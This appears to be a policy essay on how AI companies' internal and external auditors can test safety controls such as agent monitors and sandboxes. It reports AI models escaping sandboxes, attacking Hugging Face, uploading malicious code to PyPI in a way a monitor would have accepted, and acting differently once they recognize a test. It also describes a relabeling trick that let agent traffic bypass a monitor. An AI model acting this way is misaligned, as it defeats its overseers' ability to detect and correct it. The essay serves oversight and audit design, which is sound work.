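A good way to start testing whether a company's controls operate is to check its broad statements about them. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told MIT Technology Review in September that the company now monitors all its training runs, according to *Media Monitor* (2026). To check this, an internal team could compare the list of every job that used the company's training computers with the monitor's records. Any job missing from the monitor's records ran without monitoring. The team should get the list of jobs from someone other than the monitor's operators, because a run the operators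 forgot to connect to the monitor would be missing from both the list and the records.

For the runs that did have a monitor, the team can randomly sample alerts and check who answered each one, how quickly and with what result. It can also search old records for violations that should have caused an alert but didn't. OpenAI did a similar search after its model got online in September and found earlier cases of unauthorized internet access that nobody had noticed at the time, as the Chinese news site Phoenix reported in *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视* (2026).

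### How many planted violations are enough

Old records contain few known violations, so a team may have to plant some. In a hypothetical example, a monitor should catch agents that try to leave a sandbox, and the internal team wants to show that the monitor misses fewer than 1% of attempts. The team prepares records of agents trying to escape, mixes them with ordinary records and counts how many of the escape attempts the monitor misses.

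Let p be the share of violations that the monitor misses. The monitor catches any one planted case with probability 1 − p, and all n of them with probability (1 − p)^n. If p were 1%, the monitor would catch all 100 of 100 planted cases about 37% of the time, so a clean result on 100 cases is weak evidence that p is below 1%. With 299 cases, the chance falls to just under 5%, and it is lower still for any higher p. If the monitor catches all 299, the team can therefore state with 95% confidence that p is below 1%.

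If the monitor misses one case, the team needs a larger test. The team has to add the chance of exactly one miss, n × p × (1 − p)^(n−1), to the chance of none. For p = 1%, the total first drops below 5% at 473 cases.

The team has to choose between these two tests before it starts. If it ran 299 cases, saw one miss and then added another 174 to reach 473, a poor monitor would get two chances to pass. A monitor with a true miss rate of 1% would pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%, so the team could no longer claim 95% confidence.

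A good monitor can also fail the test. One that misses only 0.5% of violations has about a 22% chance of catching all 299, so a single miss does not show that the monitor is worse than the standard. The team can make such failures less likely by planning a larger test that allows a few misses, although preparing hundreds of realistic violations takes time.

Even a miss rate of 1% may be too high. If agents make 100 real attempts to escape and the monitor has a 1% chance of missing each one, there is a 63% chance that it misses at least one. Whether that is acceptable depends on what other barriers the agent would meet and how much harm it could do. The calculation also leaves out false alarms. A monitor that flagged every record would catch all 299 violations, but its operators would soon stop reading the alerts.

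### When planted cases differ from real ones

The arithmetic works only if the planted cases resemble the violations the monitor will meet in practice and are reasonably independent of one another. A team that writes 299 versions of ten tricks has tested the monitor on something closer to ten independent cases than to 299.

Mythos 5's malicious upload to PyPI shows how planted cases can mislead a team, because Anthropic's offline monitor would have accepted the model's reasoning. If a team had tested this monitor with agents that wrote openly about breaking the rules, it might have caught every one and still missed the PyPI upload. More cases of the same type would have made the team more confident without improving the test.

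Models can also recognize tests. An agent that realizes the team has staged a scenario to see whether it misbehaves may act differently than it would in real work. Anthropic's newer models took severely harmful actions in the simulated PyPI incident only once they had recognized the simulation, and another model might behave well for the same reason. In both cases, the team learns how the agent behaves when it believes nothing real is at stake.

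Prepared records avoid the problem of the agent's behavior, but the monitor is often an AI model too. It may flag a record because of signs that the record is artificial, such as an invented company name or unusually tidy files, which real violations would not have. More generally, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

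A team can make its cases more realistic by adapting records of actual incidents and placing them among real work. It can then ask people or models that have not seen the cases to pick out the planted ones. If they can do so easily, the monitor probably can too. The team can also withhold some cases from the engineers who tune the monitor, who might otherwise improve its score without improving its performance on anything new. The team still cannot calculate how far the planted cases differ from violations that nobody has thought of yet, so it should report its result as a miss rate for the kinds of cases it tried.

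### From a recorded fault to a repair

When a test fails, the team records what happened, what should have happened, the likely cause and the possible harm. It rates the fault's severity, and a manager with the authority to fix the fault agrees to a date for the repair. The cause matters because it determines what counts as a repair. If a monitor missed a run because an engineer forgot to connect it, connecting that run solves only the immediate problem. The company also needs to make it impossible, or at least difficult, to start a run without the monitor.

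The team should close the entry only after testing the repair itself, with new cases. For example, Chen said the break-ins of May and June came from flawed testing procedures that OpenAI had since dropped. An internal team could confirm this by checking whether any group still uses the old procedures and whether the new ones would have prevented the same incidents. It would also have to explain why a model got online again in September, after OpenAI had taken preventive measures.

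A company may not fix a fault that its staff find. On the day of the signing, Sheera Frenkel, Dustin Volz and Dylan Freedman of The New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had warned top executives months before the company's models attacked Hugging Face. In emails that the reporters saw, the employees worried that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said the company added no security protocols in response, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), which carried part of the report.

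OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company was committed to security and took every report or concern seriously. According to Phoenix's summary of the rest of the reply, OpenAI has internal channels for raising safety problems, acts at once on flaws that outside researchers report, and has slowed some development, but recognizes that it needs to improve its practices faster. Pusateri did not dispute the emails in his reply.

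The employees spoke anonymously, and the report does not establish that better monitoring would have stopped the attack on Hugging Face. Still, the emails are strong evidence that people who could act were warned about a missing control and put the release date first. Another internal channel for warnings would not have helped much, because the employees had already reached the top executives. The company needed a rule requiring someone either to fix the fault or to accept the risk in writing, with a copy to directors.

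Outside researchers described similar trouble. In September, the Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit that studies security and privacy, reported a flaw that could expose a ChatGPT user's private conversations on a compromised device. Its analyst Patrick Wardle said the report sat unattended in OpenAI's official program until he contacted Dane Stuckey, the company's chief information security officer, and friends who worked there. OpenAI then fixed the flaw. The people who answered Wardle were quick and helpful, so the weak point was probably the process for passing reports on. An internal team could find this by measuring how long reports take to reach an engineer.

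OpenAI staff had raised concerns about security practices even before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, according to five people cited in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). A record of faults with dates and owners would let directors see which problems keep returning, and would make it harder for new executives to treat old complaints as new.

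### The reporting line

A team that reports to the head of research has good access to information, but its findings could delay its own manager's work. A head of security or safety may understand the findings better but often runs the controls that the team checks. OpenAI employees told The New York Times that Stuckey and the company's president, Greg Brockman, made many of the day-to-day security decisions. If the internal team reported to either of them, it would be checking its own manager's decisions.

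A chief executive has more authority to order repairs, but is also responsible for launches and revenue. A board committee is further from those pressures, although directors meet too seldom to supervise staff day to day. Internal auditors usually split the reporting line. The board or its committee approves the budget and decides the head of audit's appointment, pay and removal, while a senior executive handles routine administration. This arrangement would suit the accord's internal team, and the board's control over removal may be its most important part.

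A recent dispute at OpenAI shows why. Two days after the signing, news broke that the company had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Two had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and one of those two was the technical contact for METR, the research organization OpenAI had asked to audit the incident independently. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI attributed the dismissals to mishandling of sensitive information and did not link them to METR or the investigation. The former employees denied wrongdoing in their dealings with METR and wrote that the dismissals had made colleagues afraid to speak.

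The public evidence does not settle who is right. But even if OpenAI had good grounds, staff who see investigators dismissed without a published explanation may become more cautious about what they report. Requiring the board committee to review any dismissal from the internal team would protect the team's members from retaliation, and would protect the company from suspicion of retaliation when it has a legitimate reason to dismiss someone.

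### Staffing

The team needs people who can get past a monitor, and most of those people already work on the controls. A company can transfer some of them, but they shouldn't assess their own earlier work. Under internal auditing standards, auditors are presumed not to be objective about an activity they were responsible for within the past year. Hiring professional auditors avoids this problem, but someone trained in finance may accept a technical explanation that an engineer would question.

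The team should probably include both auditors, who know how to sample records, document faults and follow them up, and engineers, who know where a control is likely to break. The company could also borrow specialists from other departments for a single test. It should avoid staffing the team entirely with people who expect to return to the research group in a few months, since they may be reluctant to criticize their future managers. AI models can help read large volumes of records, but one closely related to the monitor may miss the same things.

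### The power to stop work

The weakest version of the team can only recommend changes, which leaves it in the same position as the two OpenAI employees. A stronger version can take an unresolved fault directly to the board committee. That may be enough for a less urgent problem, such as a poorly written procedure, but a model could escape from a faulty sandbox long before the directors meet.

At the other extreme, the team could have a veto over any training run or release. It would then make some of the company's most important decisions and later have to audit the results. Executives might also withhold information from it that could lead to a veto. Pauses are expensive, and a team that stopped work over minor faults would soon lose support.

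A narrower power avoids much of this. The company can agree in advance on a few conditions under which work stops. For example, no test of dangerous capabilities may start until the monitor has passed its latest check. The staff who run the tests apply the rule, and the internal team verifies that they do. If executives want to go ahead anyway, they have to sign an exception and send it to the board committee. Under this rule, OpenAI's executives would have had to justify starting the tests, instead of the two employees having to persuade them to delay.

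## The third layer: what an external auditor examines, sees and may publish

The accord's third layer lets a company choose between an external auditor, who checks controls against stated criteria, and an external evaluator, who tests models or safeguards directly. Lawmakers have faced the same choice. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites an Illinois law, SB 315, that requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with the law. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI instead has its signatories bring in independent evaluators to test their models.

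An evaluator can find faults that an auditor would miss. In March 2026, one employee of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal agents. One monitor covered only traffic that other software had labeled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Changing a single setting could give an agent's traffic a different label, so that it bypassed the monitor. An auditor who compared the traffic labeled as Claude Code with the monitor's records would have found nothing missing.

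An evaluator, in turn, may not learn whether the monitor ran every day, so a company may need both kinds of work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by Miles Brundage of the auditing institute AVERI, uses "frontier AI auditing" to cover both. It defines the term as verifying a developer's safety and security claims and evaluating its systems and practices against relevant standards, with deep access to non-public information. Under this definition, an organization that calls itself an evaluator could also do much of an auditor's job.

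### Whether controls operate, suffice or make a model safe

Under the accord, the external auditor assesses whether controls, monitoring and detection are operating as intended. A control can pass this test and still be too weak. Suppose a company intends its monitor to read a random 5% of its agents' records and alert staff to any violation within a day, and the auditor confirms that it does. Even if the monitor detects every violation in the records it reads, an agent that breaks the rules in ten separate runs has about a 60% chance (0.95 to the tenth power) of going undetected.

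Whether the monitor meets its requirements is a separate question from whether the model is safe. A dangerous model could get past a monitor that meets every requirement, and months could pass without trouble under a broken monitor if the model is well-behaved.

An auditor's conclusions depend on how the company has described its intention. If its policy is "the monitor reads 5% of records", the auditor can only confirm the percentage. If the policy is "no agent reaches the internet without our noticing", the auditor can ask whether reading 5% of records achieves that. A company that wants a useful audit should write down the result it wants from each control as well as the procedure.

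### Scope and criteria

The contract must first state what the outsider will examine. The scope can be very small. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers one section of a risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026. That section is about catastrophic risk from models that automate research and development. METR read five passages that the public version leaves out, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) published the original review alongside the update and explained how they differ.

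A review with a small scope is cheaper and lets a few experts study one argument closely. But this review assessed an argument about risk rather than a control, so it would be hard to count as the assessment the accord describes.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company. They argue that risk comes from models, hardware and management decisions acting together, and that testing only one part can lead to the wrong conclusion about the rest. Their scope includes misuse, unintended behavior, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. That scope is much broader than the accord's list of examples, and few organizations could cover it all.

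Charnock and colleagues suggest starting with how companies monitor the AI agents they use internally, what they permit the agents to do, and whether the models behind them are aligned. METR's work at Anthropic has shown that outsiders can test the monitoring. Charnock and colleagues know of no trial in which outsiders tested the permissions, and companies may be reluctant to allow one because it would expose the layout of their defenses.

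The scope should also name the models to be audited. Brundage and colleagues define a frontier system as one whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. Using this definition in the contract would fill a gap in the accord and prevent a company from leaving out an unreleased model just because it didn't plan to sell it.

An auditor then needs criteria. The company's own policies are the easiest to use, since they already exist and staff know them, but a company can pass by writing undemanding ones. Laws are harder for the company to influence but may not cover the control being audited. Industry standards would be better than either, but the industry lacks them. In September, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what information evaluators inside a company should see or how they should report their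 findings.

Brundage and colleagues would let auditors set some of the criteria and measurements themselves. This makes it harder for a company to prepare for the test, but it also makes results harder to compare, because two auditors could measure the same monitor differently. A reasonable compromise is for the auditor to base its opinion on the company's policies and report separately on whether those policies are adequate.

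### Access

Most outside testers have used an API, which lets software send a model questions and receive its answers. A company can set up this access quickly and reveal little else. It can also give testers an unreleased version of the model or one with fewer safeguards. But testers using an API can't see the monitors, permissions and staff around the model.

An auditor with access to a model's internals, such as its weights (the numbers set in training) or its activity while it produces an answer, can run tests that don't depend on what the model writes. This access is also much riskier for the company, because stolen credentials could let an attacker copy the weights or remove the safeguards. Charnock and colleagues therefore favor bringing evaluators into the company's offices to work on its computers, which they call an embedded assessment.

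Once inside, evaluators can also use the company's systems, read its documents and question its staff. They need to combine these sources because documents may describe procedures that staff don't follow and omit weaknesses that staff know about. According to Charnock and colleagues, METR considered the labeling flaw at Anthropic "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure.

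Private documents can also be more candid than public ones. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, which METR read. That version gave a central estimate just below two and added that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was not false, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean the factor was well below two.

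Companies have reasons to limit what they share with external evaluators. An evaluator may overhear plans that a competitor would value, and a court could order the release of documents that the company has shared, as when a US court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. Companies can reduce the risk of leaks to competitors by supervising evaluators, restricting what they take away and making them wait before joining a rival. Employees may also censor themselves when an outsider is in the room, so an evaluator with wide formal access may learn less than expected.

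On the day of the signing, President Trump doubted that outsiders could do this work, telling reporters it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The investigation of OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face supports him in part. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI in July and August. They couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and they had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could have removed the first two obstacles by granting more access, but the third also requires more people and time.

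To prevent disputes, Charnock and colleagues recommend giving evaluators the same access as the company's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers. The company would have to grant requests for further access or explain why it refused. Tying access to these roles keeps it current as the company's systems change, whereas a fixed list of documents and models soon becomes outdated.

### Timing and frequency

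Evaluators have often tested the final version of a model shortly before its release, when it is almost exactly what customers will use and the company can still delay the launch. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 it arranged tests of abilities such as hacking and deception.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version is too late. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive or undermine their developers, points out that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because it arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model could also do serious damage while only employees have access to it, for instance by tampering with the training of its successor.

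Testing during training can reveal problems that later become harder to see. Charnock and colleagues report that the share of cases in which OpenAI's o3 model wrote that it might be facing a test rose from 2% to over 20% while the company trained it to be more capable. If a model stops writing such thoughts but continues to act on them, someone who sees only the final version may find no sign of them. Evaluators can test saved versions while training continues, so this need not delay a release. After release, they can look for behavior that appears only in situations nobody anticipated.

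How often to repeat the work is a separate choice. A single review is easy to arrange, but the company may agree to it only when it expects a good result. Reviews on a fixed schedule allow comparisons over time but let the company tidy up beforehand. The contract can also require a review after a specified event, such as a serious incident or a large increase in what agents may do, although the company has to admit that the event occurred. Surprise visits show normal conditions better, but security staff may have to vet visitors and prepare equipment first.

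Charnock and colleagues prefer a continuous presence, which other industries already accept. US regulators keep at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant and maintain a permanent presence at the largest banks. Continuous access would let evaluators follow a fault until it is fixed and check months later that the fix still works. But it is expensive, and people who share an office for years may become reluctant to criticize one another.

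A contract can also limit how long a finding stays valid. Brundage and colleagues propose that conclusions should lapse automatically when their main assumptions no longer hold. For example, if an auditor approved a monitor for agents without internet access, the approval would end when the company connected them to the internet.

### Publication and redaction

The accord does not require publication, so the company and the auditor have to settle in their contract what may be published. The company could keep the audit secret, confirm only that it took place, or let the auditor publish a summary or a full report. Secrecy keeps unfixed security flaws hidden and may persuade a cautious company to take part. Confirming only that an audit took place may be worse than saying nothing, because readers could assume the company passed. Other experts need the full report to check the auditor's reasoning,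 since a summary gives only the conclusions.

Charnock and colleagues recommend full reports at least every three months. They would give the evaluator control of the text and let the company correct factual errors. Some contracts might include an exit clause letting the company block the findings and disclose only the purpose and dates of the review. Such a clause could persuade a reluctant company to agree to a review, but the company would be most likely to use it when the findings were bad.

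Redaction can have a similar effect on a smaller scale. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed letting companies redact material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to third parties, but not findings merely because they are unfavorable. The rule is sensible, but "commercially sensitive" could cover a lot at a company whose main asset is its methods.

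METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much evidence a developer can remove from an external report. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

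METR had kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they mattered to its findings. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This protection is valuable because readers at least know how much is missing. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgment where another expert might have disagreed.

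### METR at Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". Six METR employees have Anthropic equipment and workspace and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic can't veto the reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic compared the team to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks, although METR relies on an agreement rather than the legal powers those examiners have.

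The announcement mentions both the accord's promise to partner with external auditors or evaluators and a commitment that Anthropic made earlier in September, but it does not state that METR's work is meant to satisfy the accord. METR's redacted assessment appeared three weeks later. The redaction right for that assessment covered any non-public information, which is wider than the right in the announcement, so the terms of each report matter more than the general description.

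Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, and with the consulting firm Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, is to test models and their safeguards and assess alignment. Anthropic's evaluators other than METR have less access and more limited rights to publish. In October the company was in early discussions with several more organizations, including Hugging Face. EconoTimes reports that Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, considers expertise and repeatable tests important alongside access. METR's labeling discovery supports Solaiman's point about expertise, because METR had to know what to try once it had access.

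### Four assessors at OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. Together they will evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Apollo and Transluce have also described their own projects.

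Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project on whether models try to undermine their own alignment, that of their successors, or the controls on them. The team will examine whether training rewards such behavior, whether tests can elicit it, whether it happens when employees use the models, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

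Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in more detail. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking. These tests are among OpenAI's controls, so the project comes close to the accord's wording even though Transluce is an evaluator.

| Engagement | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
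| METR at Anthropic | Six people with employee-like access | METR publishes; Anthropic can require narrow redactions but has no veto |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, under agreed access rules | Apollo publishes and may explain the limits of its work |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, their raw chains of thought, selected tests, past records and safety case documents | Transluce controls the text; OpenAI can request redactions; no results on internal-only models |

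The last restriction is serious because Transluce will have access to at least one model that only OpenAI's staff use, but can't publish what it finds there. Internal models carried out the attack on Hugging Face, so the public may learn nothing from Transluce about the type of model involved in OpenAI's best-known failure. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so some directors will be able to compare them with what Transluce publishes.

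Transluce describes its current access as "not comparable" to an employee's. If it needs more, OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the board committee. It will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. It plans a more complete assessment in early 2027.

That falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September. Several AI safety researchers told reporters that the program was far weaker than promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but makes the same complaint. He considers it plausible, however, that the agreements fulfill OpenAI's commitments under the accord, as the company claims. The accord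 sets no level of access, so the agreements could satisfy it and still fall short of Altman's promise.

Transluce's six weeks begin in early December, so its staff should finish their visit around mid-January. Apollo's four months cannot end before mid-March. OpenAI aims to have its board committee meet by the end of January. If it does, the committee may have early results from Transluce but only a partial view from Apollo.

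### Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia

Google and Meta, along with Anthropic and OpenAI, have already given METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The companies also answered a detailed questionnaire about how they used and monitored AI agents, and METR could publish without their approval. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The exercise shows that Google and Meta can accept such terms, although it ended six months before the signing and so could not have been meant to fulfill the accord.

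Neither xAI nor Nvidia took part. Charnock and colleagues note that Elon Musk has since expressed general support for embedded assessments. That support does not commit xAI to a particular evaluator, scope or right to publish. Google DeepMind's safety framework provides for external evaluations "as appropriate", so the company decides each time whether one is appropriate.

### Assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to express how much confidence these engagements can justify. At level 1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly vouch for a particular system. They considered this the best existing practice in January 2026 and recommend it as a minimum for frontier AI. At level 2, which they want the leading companies to reach soon, auditors see more private information, depend less on the company's statements and consider risks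 across the company.

Levels 3 and 4 require auditors to take even less on trust. At level 4, they could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. According to the paper, neither level is feasible yet, so a company could still hide a serious problem from even the best audit in 2026.

Transluce's pilot is probably at level 1, because its unusually good access covers a narrow subject and OpenAI selects much of the material. Apollo's project is closer to level 2 because it is broader and follows models from training into internal use, but it concentrates on one type of misbehavior. METR's position at Anthropic is the best candidate for level 2, if METR's staff can choose what to examine and check Anthropic's statements against its systems. METR's earlier review of a single section of a risk report would be at level 1 at most.

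Any such grading is approximate, because evaluators can receive less access than their contract specifies. Staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce were also among the many contributors to the paper that proposed the levels. This doesn't make the scale wrong, but a company or regulator that adopted it might want someone else to assign the grades.

### A narrow and a broad engagement

Suppose two signatories each monitor their internal agents and keep dangerous tests offline. The first hires an audit firm for three weeks. The firm takes the company's list of controls and written procedures as given. It checks that the monitor's records match the company's list of agent sessions, samples 100 alerts to see whether staff answered them on time, and inspects the settings of several sandboxes. It finds no significant exceptions and sends a confidential opinion to the board committee.

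The second company gives a team of auditors and evaluators permanent desks. They make the same checks and also try to get agents past the monitor, test models during training, and interview the staff who answer alerts at night. They can follow an unexpected finding into another department and return later to test a repair. They publish a report every three months, from which the company can remove sensitive details but not unfavorable conclusions.

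Both companies would satisfy the clause, because in each case an independent outsider has assessed whether the controls are operating as intended. The narrow audit is also useful. It would expose a monitor that nobody had switched on or alerts that nobody had answered, it would reveal few secrets, and the firm could finish it before the committee's first meeting. A company that has never had an outside audit might reasonably start with this one.

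But if both companies had the labeling flaw that METR found at Anthropic, the audit firm would probably miss it, because the list of sessions and the monitor would depend on the same labels and their records would agree. The mixed team would have a good chance of finding the flaw, and would then publish it. The second company would appear to have weaker controls because its faults were public and its rival had a clean opinion, even though the rival had the same flaw and didn't know it.

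## Who counts as an independent auditor

The accord calls for an "independent" external auditor or evaluator but sets no test of independence and requires no qualifications. Avani Desai, chief executive of the assessment firm Schellman, criticized this omission in Fortune on 6 November. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Desai argues that two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of "vastly different levels of rigor and objectivity". One might hire a firm that helped design its controls, agree on a narrow scope and receive a favorable report. Customers could then mistake the report for approval of the whole system.

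Schellman sells assessments of this kind, as the article discloses. Three days later, Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another assessment firm, also asked for rules in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), partly because careless auditors can undercut careful ones. Both firms would probably gain business if AI companies had to hire qualified assessors. Anyone can read the accord and see that the definitions are missing, so this interest does not weaken the criticism, but it is a reason for caution about the remedies. For example, Desai recommends accreditation where appropriate, and Schellman already offers accredited services, while a research nonprofit may have no accreditation.

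Desai's other proposals, such as disclosing commercial relationships before work begins, explaining the methods and having the quality of the work independently reviewed, would suit any kind of assessor. But a company also has to decide who chooses the auditor, who pays and how long the auditor stays. Financial auditors in the United States have worked under detailed rules on these points for more than 20 years.

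### The rules for financial auditors

In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Enron, whose accounts had hidden large debts, collapsed the next year. In response, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, which changed how public companies deal with their auditors.

**Selection and payment.** Under the Act, a committee of independent directors appoints the auditor, sets the fee and oversees the work, so the managers who prepare the accounts no longer choose who checks them. But the company still pays the auditor, who would lose that income by losing the client. An AI company could easily copy this arrangement by having its board committee hire the external auditor. If the head of safety does the hiring instead, the auditor will be reporting on the person who decides whether to renew the contract.

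An auditor can't sell certain services, such as bookkeeping or designing financial computer systems, to a company whose accounts it audits. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, lengthened the list of banned services in January 2003, according to FindLaw. FindLaw's *Corporate Governance Redefined* explains that the directors' committee has to approve the remaining services in advance.

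For an AI company, the equivalent rule would exclude anyone who had designed the monitor or written the policy under review. The SEC also bars auditors from most business partnerships with their clients. A similar rule for AI companies would probably prevent Accenture from serving as Anthropic's independent auditor. In December 2025, the two companies announced a joint business group and a plan to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. Accenture's tests of Anthropic's models may still be useful, but readers should know about the partnership when weighing the results.

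**Length of service.** The partner who leads an audit must hand over to a colleague after five years, but the firm can stay for decades. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) notes that three former SEC chairmen wanted companies to change firms as well, but that Congress did not adopt the idea. At an AI company, a new team might need months to learn how the monitors fit together, and rotating the lead staff rather than the firm would preserve more of that knowledge. A fixed term of two or three years, which only the board committee could cut short, would also protect an auditor from dismissal after an unwelcome report.

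People's past jobs can also create conflicts of interest. An audit firm can't audit a public company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that company's audit for the firm within the past year. AI researchers often move between developers and evaluators. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, for example, used to work at OpenAI. Banning everyone with such a history would exclude many of the people who understand frontier models best. Disclosing past jobs and keeping people from auditing their own past work would be more practical.

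**Oversight of auditors.** The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which registers audit firms, inspects their work and can punish them. The SEC oversees the PCAOB. Inspectors visit the largest firms every year and reopen some of their completed audits to see whether the evidence supported the opinion. The PCAOB's budget for 2027 is $350 million (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). The PCAOB covers the auditors of thousands of companies, so a similar body for six AI developers could be far smaller.

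Under the accord, nobody checks the external auditors' work, so if an auditor overlooks a broken monitor, the mistake may come to light only when a model gets past the monitor. In finance, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees auditors, but its approach is changing. Its chair, Demetrios Logothetis, has set out plans to revamp inspections (Cohn, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*, June 2026). The PCAOB has also proposed dropping a 2024 requirement that the largest audit firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). An AI company that borrows the financial rules should therefore consider which version it wants.

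### The Gujarat experiment

Under Sarbanes-Oxley, the client still pays the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and two other economists, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to test what happens when that changes too.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required heavily polluting factories to hire an auditor who measured their emissions three times a year and reported to the regulator. The rules required the regulator to recertify audit teams every two years, allowed it to disqualify firms that filed false reports, and barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants chose and paid their own auditors. Some auditors offered reports for as little as $200 to $300, less than the cost of taking the measurements, so they were probably inventing some of the numbers.

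The experiment covered 473 plants in two industrial regions during 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose about half of the plants for a new system and left the others under the old one. In the new system:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, which was enough to do the work properly. Plants in the old system paid about 24,000 on average.
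- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' earned more.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, which is strong evidence that the incentives made the difference, rather than a change in which firms took part.

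About six months after the last audits, the researchers arranged for new measurements at both groups of plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, mainly because of cleaner wastewater. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this gap, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the highest readings. The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, because the improvement came from the worst polluters. These plants had the most to fear from an honest report, because the regulator usually reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for very large violations.

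The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they can't tell how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. Without rechecks, for instance, an auditor could keep the higher fee and continue to invent readings. The experiment lasted only two years, and the engineers might eventually have started colluding with the auditors.

### What carries over to AI

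The Gujarat auditors were already certified and had term limits, but false reporting was still widespread while the plants controlled the auditors' income. AI companies should not expect accreditation alone to work better.

A well-known AI evaluator is less likely to invent results outright, because it would lose its reputation if anyone found out. But it could still please a client by accepting a narrow scope or describing a serious fault gently. Duflo and colleagues suggest that reputation gives auditors better incentives in a concentrated market, though they add that US experience shows reputation isn't enough without oversight. With only six signatories as buyers, an evaluator that offends one may also lose a large part of its possible work.

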